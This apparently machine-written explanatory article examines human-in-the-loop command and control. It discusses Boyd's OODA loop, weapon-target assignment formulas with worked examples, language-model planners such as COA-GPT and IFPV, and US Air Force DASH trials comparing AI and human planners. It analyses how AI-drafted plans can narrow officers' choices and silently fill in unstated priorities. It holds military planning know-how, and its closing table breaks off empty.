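# Humans in the loop in military command and control, and the limits of AI autonomy against an adversary

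## What are command and control, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing armed forces. Someone with authority tells them what to do, and someone watches what they are doing and corrects it. For most of history people did all of this themselves, with messengers and maps and later with radios and computers. Armed forces now also use AI to sort intelligence, match weapons to targets and draft plans. Most still say that a person must make or approve the decision, an arrangement called "human in the loop". Officers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether that person is needed, and for which decisions.

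In September 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas in which American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from six companies worked on the same planning problems. One problem was how to protect a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the people had an hour, most had trained only for air operations, and the organizers deliberately put them under pressure. People and software received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, which ranged from broad guidance to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their odds of defeating a given target. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* lists the factors the software took into account: risk, fuel, time, routes and which forces to send together.

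Each side had to produce a course of action (COA), a candidate plan for achieving a mission that states who does what, where, when and with which means. If the mission is "Protect the ship", a COA might begin "Two fighters from the northern base arrive by 14:00 and circle the ship while a third aircraft jams any radar that looks for it." Software that drafts such plans and leaves others to carry them out is a decision-support system. Protecting the ship is a military problem because it takes place in an adversarial environment, a setting in which an opponent watches, deceives and adapts to make one's plans fail.

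### Authority and monitoring

Command is the exercise of authority over forces, and control is monitoring and adjusting what they do. For example, ordering fighters out on a mission is command, while noticing that one is short of fuel and changing the rota is control.

NATO defines both command and control as kinds of authority. Command is an individual's authority to direct forces, and control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organizations do, including responsibility for putting orders into effect. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes these definitions but reports that nobody has a straightforward one. Critics think the terms encourage rigid hierarchy. Defenders answer that some jobs need hierarchy, especially nuclear deterrence, where a government has to be certain that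 subordinates will follow orders.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas the Marine Corps adopted, drew a sharp distinction between command and control. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd (1987) held that command must give clear direction and shape what the forces do, while control must only find out what is happening, invisibly and without interfering. He was not happy with this result, since "control" ordinarily means restraint, and he ended the briefing by proposing "appreciation and leadership" as a better name. The distinction is still useful for thinking about machines, because software can take over much of the monitoring before anyone gives it the authority to issue orders.

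Boyd also complained about how institutions responded to failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and Desert One, the abandoned attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. He said they called for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. He thought the solution was people who had shared enough experience to understand one another without long messages.

### From mission to orders

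Staffs, the officers who prepare a commander's choices, follow an established method instead of inventing one for each emergency. An older U.S. Army field manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, says the Army's method is meant to give commanders the conditions for effective decisions, and warns that staffs need time and training to become expert in it.

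In the ship example, with some details invented, higher headquarters orders the staff to keep the ship safe until a tug arrives. The staff works out what that involves (how long the tow will take, who might attack, which forces are free) and sends a warning order so that units can start getting ready. The commander then states an intent, which briefly gives the purpose and desired end of the operation. Here it might be to keep the crew alive and the ship out of enemy hands, and not to fire first. The intent guides units when the plan no longer fits. If the tug is six hours late and the ship drifts toward a hostile coast, a pilot who knows the intent can act sensibly without waiting for new orders. Soldiers call this way of working mission command, and Black and colleagues report disagreement over whether most NATO militaries practice it or only support it in principle.

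Planners next develop courses of action (COAs). The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning* lists the commander's intent among the inputs at this stage, along with the approved mission statement and the commander's guidance. Planners set out where their own forces, the adversary and the population are, give each unit a purpose and then its tasks, and put the actions in order. They test each COA, usually by playing it through against the enemy's likely replies, and compare the ones that hold up. The commander chooses one, perhaps with changes, and the staff writes the orders. The manual's list ends there, but control then begins, because the boats, the weather and the enemy all keep moving.

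The AI tools in Las Vegas did one part of this, generating COAs. Breaking Defense notes that this is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force team's own scheme. People had already written the intent and supplied the tables of weapons and their odds. That preparation moved the problem some way toward what planners can call an explicit task, one whose goal, options and measure of success can be written down in advance. Finding the fighter that can reach the ship soonest with enough fuel to stay is an explicit task, while working out why a fishing fleet has turned up beside the ship at dusk is much less so.

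### Boyd's loop, and the step that enemies attack

A list of planning steps describes one side. On the other side a second staff is doing the same work and trying to ruin the first one's. Boyd's best-known idea, the OODA loop, describes how the two collide. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. (He first used "sensing" for the opening step, and gave it up because nobody could keep a straight face at "SODA loops".)

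Observing means taking in the surroundings and one's own place in them. For example, radar shows three small boats eight miles from the ship. Orienting means making sense of that information. The appendix to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* describes orientation as a set of filters, made of experience, culture, education and genetic inheritance, through which new information passes as the mind takes it apart and reassembles it. The boats may be fishermen, scouts, or bait to draw the fighters away. Deciding means picking a response, which Boyd treated as a hypothesis, and acting tests it. If a fighter makes a low pass, the boats may scatter or hold their course, and either result is a new observation.

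Boyd's own sketch, from June 1995, has feedback running from the later steps to the earlier ones. It also has channels of "implicit guidance and control" that run from orientation straight to observation and to action. What people already believe guides where they look, and sometimes lets them act without a separate decision. The familiar picture of four arrows in a circle is not Boyd's, and the appendix calls it a gross oversimplification.

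Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He also equated the OODA loop with the C2 loop, so getting inside an enemy's loop means getting inside that enemy's command and control. An enemy who cannot stop the ship's radar from turning can still manipulate what it detects. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* argues that uncertainty slows orientation and lowers the quality of decisions well before an opponent panics. If a staff mistakes bait for an attack, moving quickly sends its fighters the wrong way sooner. This is why INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, treats "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as an oversimplification of Boyd.

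Much of the argument about AI in command is about this step. Few people doubt that software can take in data and trigger an action faster than a person can. People disagree about whether software, or a tired officer, can tell fishermen from bait when an enemy has worked to make the two look alike.

### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" refers to a person's position in such a cycle. Suppose the software guarding the ship classifies one of the three boats as an attacker and can direct a missile at it.

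With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The screen shows the boat and the proposed missile, and the ship does not fire until an officer approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The officer sees a countdown, and the missile launches unless she cancels. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. If the boat has fired first and its missile is seconds away, the ship's guns fire before the officer has finished reading the alert.

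These positions describe an action at a given moment more than a type of machine, and one ship could pass through all of them in an afternoon. The boundary between "on" and "out" also depends on how much time the officer has to intervene. If she has two seconds to cancel an action but checks the screen only every ten, she is out of the loop, whatever term is used in the manual. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than specifying a person's position in the loop.

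*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, divides autonomy into five levels. At the first, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At the second, it ranks the options and shapes the courses of action. At the third, it carries out limited tasks under supervision, and at the fourth, it selects and executes actions within a mission that people authorized beforehand. At the fifth, no one has a say at the moment of execution. Annett and Giordano argue that as autonomy rises, human judgment shifts to the people who design the system and set its limits.

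Even a decision-support system, which never acts, can narrow an officer's choice before she approves anything. For example, the tool might offer her three COAs, all built around fighters, because nobody entered two nearby coast guard cutters in its tables. She compares the three carefully and picks the best, so the decision is formally hers, but she never considers the cutters. Annett and Giordano say that this has already happened in intelligence and surveillance work, where machine-selected options narrow the choice before human review begins. The effect is plausible, but their essay names no particular deployment and does not measure it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors it has not flagged, would make the effect worse.

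Human staffs filter options too. A general who gets three COAs from her colonels doesn't see any they left out. But commanders can bypass their staffs. Boyd quotes the historian Martin van Creveld on Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967, who spent most of his time at his subordinates' command posts or in a helicopter between them. Gavish saw no substitute for "looking into a subordinate's eyes, listening to his tone of voice". He also listened in on his units' radio networks, and by his own account once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. An officer with a few minutes to choose between three COAs on a screen can't rely on such cues. She needs another way to question what she sees, and Annett and Giordano count the ability to understand, challenge or override the output as part of meaningful involvement.

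### Levels of war

How much a missing option matters depends on the size of the decision. Soldiers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is a single fight, in which a commander might decide which aircraft covers the ship for the next hour. The operational level joins fights into a campaign, in which a commander might decide whether to pull an escort away from a landing 300 miles to the north. At the strategic level, governments decide what the fighting is for and whether to shoot at another state's boats when that could start a war.

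At higher levels of command, goals are usually harder to write down and there is more time to think. A person's approval might therefore add little when a gun has to hit an incoming missile, but a great deal when a government is choosing between war and peace. However, decisions at one level can affect the others. For example, a tactical missile strike that kills fishermen can become a diplomatic problem the same day. The Las Vegas experiment dealt with tactical courses of action, so its results apply only indirectly to campaigns and wars.

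### Two claims

People who defend keeping a human in the loop often combine two claims. The first is that AI does well at explicit tasks but badly at proposing courses of action in unpredictable settings. The second is that a human is therefore necessary.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the Air Force's experiments, came close to this when he spoke to reporters in September 2025. In a previous round, AI tools had written attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as expecting the Air Force to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future", both to check that the COAs were viable and to make the decision. Evaluators call a COA viable if they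 judge that forces could carry it out and that it would be tactically sound. In the next round, the one with the drifting ship, 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human teams'. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave Breaking Defense many caveats about that comparison and described the tools as parts of a larger system rather than replacements for planners.

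Claude had given the person two jobs, checking that plans are viable and making the decision. Checking becomes less useful as machines improve, and it only helps if the person catches the errors. The person may be needed to make the decision for other reasons, such as who answers for the deaths or who has the right to risk them, and a viability score doesn't measure those. The claim about ability therefore doesn't settle whether a human is necessary or would help.

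## How does software produce a course of action?

Planning software mostly works in one of two ways. Optimization software scores possible plans and returns the best-scoring one, but someone has to turn the problem into numbers first. A language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, writes a plan as it would any other text, and other software can then test the draft. It can start from a paragraph of English, but it has to fill in whatever the paragraph leaves out.

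### Matching weapons to targets

The textbook case of optimization is weapon-target assignment. A defender has several weapons, several targets are approaching, and the software decides which weapon to fire at which target. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write the problem as choosing the assignment that minimizes

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

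Here j numbers the targets and i numbers the weapons. Vⱼ is the value someone assigns to target j to show how much it matters to destroy it. pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives the shot. xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon must go to exactly one target. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons aimed elsewhere don't change the product. Π multiplies the survival probabilities for all the weapons sent at one target, and Σ adds up the results for all the targets. The total is the expected surviving value, which is the average value that would survive if the same engagement took place many times.

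For example, suppose two hostile boats are closing on the drifting ship. Target 1 carries missiles, and the staff values it at 10. Target 2 carries machine guns and gets a 6. Weapon A homes in on heat (infrared) and has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.5 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon B uses radar and has a 0.6 chance against either. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Value left, clear sky | Value left, cloud |
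|---|---|---|
| A to target 1, B to target 2 | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| A to target 2, B to target 1 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Both to target 1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Both to target 2 | 11.2 | 12.2 |

In clear weather the first plan is best. It leaves 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 point from target 1 and 6 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.4 points from target 2, for a total of 3.4. Sending both weapons to target 1 nearly guarantees that boat's destruction but leaves all 6 points of the other.

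Now suppose cloud comes in and cuts A's odds to 0.2 and 0.1, but nobody updates the table. The software still recommends the first plan because it is the best one by the old numbers. That plan now leaves 10.4, while sending both weapons to target 1 would leave 9.2. This is how a tool can produce a neat plan that uses the wrong sensor for the weather, as happened in one of the Air Force's trials.

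The method can handle uncertainty that the staff can estimate. If a forecaster gives the chance of cloud, the staff can average the odds of a hit over clear and cloudy conditions, and in this example the original plan stays best until cloud is more than about 71 percent likely. But the method can't account for factors that nobody thought to enter. The formula also assumes that shots fail independently, which is false when ten infrared missiles fly into the same cloud.

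In the dynamic version of the problem, "shoot-look-shoot", the defender fires some weapons, checks the damage and plans again with the weapons that are left. Suppose the defender fires A at target 1 and only then decides where to aim B. In clear weather this lowers the expected surviving value from 3.4 to 3.16, because B can go after target 1 in the one case in ten where A misses. Under the unnoticed cloud it lowers the value from 10.4 to 8.48, which is the best that even a defender who knew about the cloud could do with these two weapons. The defender only needs to see that target 1 is still afloat, but that requires an accurate look at the result of the first shot, and there must be time for a second.

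Pytlak and colleagues' software makes a plan for all the remaining time, carries out only the first part, observes what happened and plans again. This avoids having to work out the best response to every possible result in advance, which is infeasible for large battles because 100 targets can survive or die in about 10³⁰ combinations.

Even without a second look, the number of possible plans grows quickly. Ten weapons and ten targets allow 10 billion plans, and with 400 of each the number of plans has more than a thousand digits. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Solving the original formulation with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Newer methods treat a whole set of weapons aimed at one target as a single "pattern". They start with a few promising patterns and add another only when a calculation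 shows that it could improve the plan. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) scaled this approach to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Pytlak and colleagues ran the method on a desktop computer and solved a case with 400 of each in about half a second.

The hard part of this step is now the inputs, which people or other programs supply, rather than the search. In air defense, an earlier step called threat assessment classifies each object and estimates its intent from clues such as its path and its distance from the defended area. Likewise, a person or another program has already decided whether the boats are attackers or fishermen before the assignment software runs.

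The basic formula also makes every weapon fire. Pytlak and colleagues point out that nobody does this in practice, for economic reasons. A commander who wants to keep some missiles in reserve needs a version that allows for it, and someone then has to decide how much saving a missile for tomorrow is worth compared with using it against a boat today.

### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) took the second approach in *COA-GPT*. At the US Army's research laboratory, they built an assistant around GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old.

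The model received a description of the mission and standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one command. It was to produce plans that were feasible, suited to the mission, different from one another and "acceptable", which meant balancing cost and risk against the advantage gained. The instructions did not quantify that balance. They also included a few sentences of doctrine listing forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and the flank attack.

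The mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The model received a short text with the positions of four bridges and a structured list of each unit's identity number, type, side and coordinates. In some runs it also received a map image. It returned a named plan with a short explanation and an order for each unit, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

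A person then saw the plan as arrows on a map and replied in ordinary language, and the model revised it. To make the comparisons fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each moving on enemy artillery.

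Each version of the system produced five plans, and each plan was tested ten times in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across a bridge.

With text alone and no human comments, COA-GPT outscored the earlier AI methods on average. The best of those had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT produced its plans in seconds and needed no training on the scenario. After human comments, its best version scored an average of 3.4 percent below a human expert. But its plans lost more friendly units than those of either the expert or the other AI methods.

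Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The expert controlled units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the game, while each of COA-GPT's units followed the one order it got at the start. In other ways the test favored the software. The enemy followed a script. Most of its units waited at fixed positions near the crossings, and one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The human comments also included much of the tactics, since someone had already worked out that the enemy's aircraft and artillery mattered most. The 3.4 percent figure is therefore the result of a person and a model working together against an enemy that didn't adapt.

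The scoring rule also set the relative value of friendly and enemy units, which commanders argue about. Losing a friendly unit subtracted as many points as destroying an enemy unit added, so trading them one for one left the score unchanged. A commander with no reinforcements might have wanted to count friendly losses much more heavily.

According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT has since become an experimental platform in which researchers can swap components. Soldiers tried it in July 2026 at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California.

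### Planners, checkers and a simulated enemy

Newer designs divide the work between several programs. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Zhengzhou University in China. Planning starts with the commander's intent in prose and also uses a list of every platform's position, condition and ammunition.

A component called Pathfinder proposes routes that avoid the worst of the air defenses. Analyst quickly simulates each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time. Planner then turns the routes into a schedule of where each bomber and fighter will fly and when it will fire. Language models can write schedules that break physical limits, so Validator uses fixed rules to check the resources, timing and logic of the actions. If it finds a violation, it sends the details back to Planner, which repairs that part of the schedule.

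The finished plan then runs in a simulator against another language model, which reacts to the attack. Huang and colleagues trained this opponent on records from the simulator to predict where the attackers would go and shift its defenses. The attackers must stick to their plan so that the test measures the plan, not their improvisation. After repeated runs, a formula ranks the candidate plans, rewarding success and subtracting points for losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned routes.

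Splitting up the work helped. Against a simpler opponent, the full system's plans succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when a single language model wrote the plan in one step. Without Pathfinder, success fell to 65 percent, below the single model's rate, so having more components was not enough by itself. Against the reacting opponent, the full system's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the next best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

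Simulation also exposed a flaw that a language model missed when it read the plan. Huang and colleagues had the model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, then compared both rankings with the simulator's. The model ranked Plan 2 fourth because the plan looked reasonable, but in the simulator its aircraft flew into concentrated fire and it came sixth, where the experts had also placed it. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were reversed. The simulator's ranking deserves some caution, because elsewhere the paper gives success rates for seven plans numbered the same way, and there Plan 7, which came last in the ranking, does best.

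The simulator is also two-dimensional, each battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the same team built the planner, the opponent and the test. The results are good evidence that drafting, checking and simulating plans works better than drafting alone, but weaker evidence of how such plans would perform against a real air defense network.

### Which steps are explicit?

The steps of planning differ in how much someone can write down in advance:

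| Step | What the software needs | How explicit the step is |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Distances, speeds, fuel loads | Arithmetic gives the answer |
| Routing | A map, known threats, a penalty for danger | Explicit once someone sets the penalty |
| Pairing weapons with targets | Odds and target values | Explicit once both are in the table |
| Enemy intent | A list of what the enemy may be trying to do | Partly explicit, since the list may omit the truth |
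| Priorities | How much each goal matters | Implicit until a commander chooses |
| Acceptable loss | What the mission is worth in people and equipment | Implicit until a commander chooses |

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) distinguish between specified and implied tasks. Software can extract a specified task, such as securing a hill, from the text of an order from headquarters. An implied task, such as securing the road to the hill first, is not written in the order, so a commander has to infer it. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korea, propose using a language model for both. They have designed a system but have not tested it, and they would leave final authority with commanders.

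In their design, the software would start from the enemy's doctrine, which might call for command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. It would fit that pattern to the actual terrain, add the units that sensors have found and estimate where the rest are. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The software would then select the enemy's most likely course of action and play the friendly plans against it. This is a sensible way to organize what a staff knows, but if the enemy has positioned its guns contrary to its doctrine, every later calculation will start from a mistake.

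Testing against a single enemy plan can also make one's own plan look better than it is. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) ran 50 invented scenarios in a simple simulation. Friendly plans won 92 percent of them when the enemy had one randomly generated response, and 82 percent when the enemy could generate eight and use the best. The exact percentages mean little outside that simulation, but the drop makes sense. Software can try many more enemy responses than a tired staff can, but only those its designers gave it some way to represent. When an enemy does something strange, someone has to work out why, a kind of reasoning called abduction.

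Better sensors or a better model might reveal the enemy's intent, such as whether the fishermen really are fishermen. But no forecast can show which priorities or acceptable losses are right, because those are the commander's choices. In the example of the two boats, if she valued target 2 at 0.5 instead of 6, the best clear-weather plan would send both weapons to target 1, even though the boats, the weapons and the weather had not changed.

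Designers of planning systems have to decide how much each criterion counts. Vidra and colleagues score plans with a weight of 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for risk. Huang and colleagues also use weights to combine success, losses and ammunition. If nobody changes the weights between missions, the system will rank plans by the same standard for a commander who writes "hold at any cost" and one who writes "bring everyone home."

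People choose bad measures even without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the example of American forces using enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Even accurate counts would have revealed little about the enemy's determination to keep fighting, and software built to maximize them would have found better ways to raise the body count. Gallitelli cites a historical study in which only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure was effective.

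### What the commander's intent leaves out

Language models seem to offer a way around this, because a commander can state what she wants in prose. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) writes that someone had to program the goals of older systems in advance, while an agent based on a language model can take a goal in plain words, split it into smaller goals and reorder them as events unfold. An agent told to maintain air superiority over an area might plan surveillance, identify threats and coordinate interceptors, then rearrange all of this when a new aircraft appears on radar. Davidovic argues that the work of interpretation then moves from the commander to the software. She reasons mainly from how such agents work, and says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using them to combine battlefield data. Even so, in January 2026 the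 Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

The intent in the ship example was to keep the crew alive and the ship out of enemy hands without firing first. A staff officer can understand that in seconds, but it leaves open which goal comes first if taking the crew off would let the enemy capture the ship, whether jamming a boat's radar counts as firing first, and how many aircraft the ship is worth.

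Any plan a language model writes implies answers to these questions, even if nobody asked them. A plan that has an aircraft jamming the boats at 14:00 assumes that jamming is allowed. The answers depend on the model's training, its instructions and the wording of the intent. In weapon-target assignment, an officer can see that the staff valued the boats at 10 and 6 and can object, but in a prose plan she has to infer the values from where the aircraft go.

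Human subordinates fill in gaps too, and they can ask when they are unsure. An agent can also ask, and Davidovic lists deciding when to seek human input as one of the abilities of such systems. But an agent loses much of its speed if it asks about everything, and it has to guess well if it rarely asks.

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller et al., 2024) lists inferring people's intentions for long, complicated plans among the open problems, along with modeling what other agents intend to do. Two years later, according to the U.S. Army, COA-GPT's program manager, Amar Marathe, still called communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. His team now lets leaders direct the software by drawing on a shared map. An arrow can show where the fighters should go, but not how many of them the commander would sacrifice to save the ship.

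As a partial fix, the model could list its assumptions before it plans, including a number for each priority and a limit on losses, so that the commander can correct them. This would make some of the implicit steps explicit again, but it would use up some of the time the software saved and cover only the assumptions the model listed.

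## How do machine-made plans compare with those of human staffs?

The most direct evidence comes from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force ran three in 2025, including the one with the drifting ship, which was the last that year, and at least two more in 2026. In each, companies and a team of military programmers build tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools and report problems to the programmers.

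The trials follow an Air Force scheme that splits C2 into 52 decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 13 of these belong to battle management, and the rest to battle command, planning and analysis. The trials have covered three of the 13: what to do about an object, which weapon or aircraft should do it, and what else the mission needs.

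### Faster, with about as many mistakes

The first trial, in April 2025, dealt with the first of these decisions. Software had to work out which actions, such as bombing, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. In an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time, said that average decision time fell seven-fold, that the software produced three times as many valid answers, and that its errors were "on par with human error". The unaided round came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but hardly all of it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making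 ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, rather than an AI commander that orders lethal force.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, posed a more complex version of the weapon-target problem. Seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the trial for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Battle managers ran 45-minute simulations of an attack on a generic "red" enemy. They could call on Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft.

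Major General Claude said the software took about eight seconds to produce 10 COAs, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. These figures give the 400-fold speed-up per plan. Ohlund put the advantage at only 16-fold, and one airman told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. They may have been timing different things. Everyone agrees that the software was much faster, but by how much is uncertain.

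Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Days later, Claude told reporters that its COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable", a contrast noted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. Ohlund said about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If the human staffs did about as well, many of their plans would also have failed.

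But at the same error rate, software that produces many more plans also produces many more bad ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, an officer would get about 90 bad options for each problem, compared with about one from a staff that offered her three plans with the same error rate. She won't read 300 plans, so she depends on how the software ranks them. The tools did rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but the official figures for DASH-2 don't include a separate accuracy rate for the top-ranked options.

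### Who can check the software?

Claude wanted a human in the loop partly because of errors such as choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day, which he expected programmers to fix. He told Breaking Defense that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, and that a system for real use would take longer to program. He told The War Zone that even with a lot of automation, a human would have to "decide this is the right thing to do".

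Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's C2 and battle management programs, spoke at the same conference about how people could check the software's work. He argued that if each use of AI is narrow, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This seems right for the infrared weapon, since an experienced operator would know that clouds are a problem.

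However, these tools are most useful when they suggest something operators would not have thought of, which is also when their intuition is weakest. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance plane, though a satellite might do the job without putting the plane in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool can suggest the satellite, but he may not be able to tell whether the suggestion is good.

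### 97 percent against 48

DASH-3 was already under way when Claude spoke. Participants had to generate full COAs, which add support such as refueling, intelligence and jamming to the main action. The tools could produce a COA in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's COAs, 97 percent were viable, compared with 48 percent of those made by people. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. The result appears to contradict Claude's remarks about the previous round, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

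The 97 percent came from a single tool, and seven teams took part. Luck is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A score that rounds to 97 percent takes at least 29 plans, 28 of them viable, and a tool no better than the staffs would almost never manage that, even as the best of seven. However, one tool's plans probably resemble each other, so 29 plans are not 29 separate tests. The bigger problem is that the Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance. Its release has no scores for the other tools or for the best group of people, so it doesn't show how an average tool would compare with an average staff.

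The company behind the best tool had also prepared the briefing pack for its software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that it had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a usable form. The tool's time of under a minute excludes this work, although the staff's 19 minutes probably exclude the time they spent reading the pack. Messy data had caused trouble at DASH-2, where tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. Cropsey counts incompatible data formats among his toughest problems. In a war, reports would keep arriving from many units in many formats, and a person or a program would have to clean them up each time.

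The people were at a disadvantage, partly by design. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real performance data is classified, and getting permission to use it with new software could have taken months, so the organizers supplied unclassified approximations that were unfamiliar to the staff. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

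The 48 percent therefore comes from hurried people working outside their specialty with unfamiliar numbers. It is a poor guide to how a full staff would do with its own databases and a specialist for each kind of force, though it may be a reasonable one for a depleted headquarters early in a war. Ohlund's team chose problems that cross service boundaries because it expects future battles to involve such problems.

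The trial also did little to test the error that Claude had described. According to the U.S. Air Force, the simulation did not fully include weather, and the people running it added weather effects by hand, such as an airfield closure or a delay. A tool could have scored 97 percent without having to account for clouds blocking an infrared weapon's view of its target.

A mediocre plan may still count as viable, such as one that sends twelve aircraft where four would do. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. Staffs would probably use such tools the same way, but the published results include no score for plans that people and software made together, so readers can't tell whether people like Nguyen improved the 80 percent solutions or spoiled some of the good ones. Ohlund said none of the six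 companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

These caveats reduce the machine's advantage in quality, but at least one tool was already good at proposing courses of action in September 2025 for tactical problems with clean data and known odds. Even if a full staff of specialists had also reached 97 percent, the best tool would have matched it in a fraction of the time.

### Joining the steps together

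In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger trial called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third built COAs around the matches. The three tools could come from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

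Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tool. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the trial, saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of COAs in the second week. The release includes no accuracy figure with these remarks. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

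Accuracy matters more when tools work in a chain, because a mistake at the start can spoil everything after it. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then the chance that n steps are all right is pⁿ. The table gives the result for the three steps in MASH and for all 13 battle management decisions:

| Chance that each step is right | All 3 steps right | All 13 steps right |
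|---|---|---|
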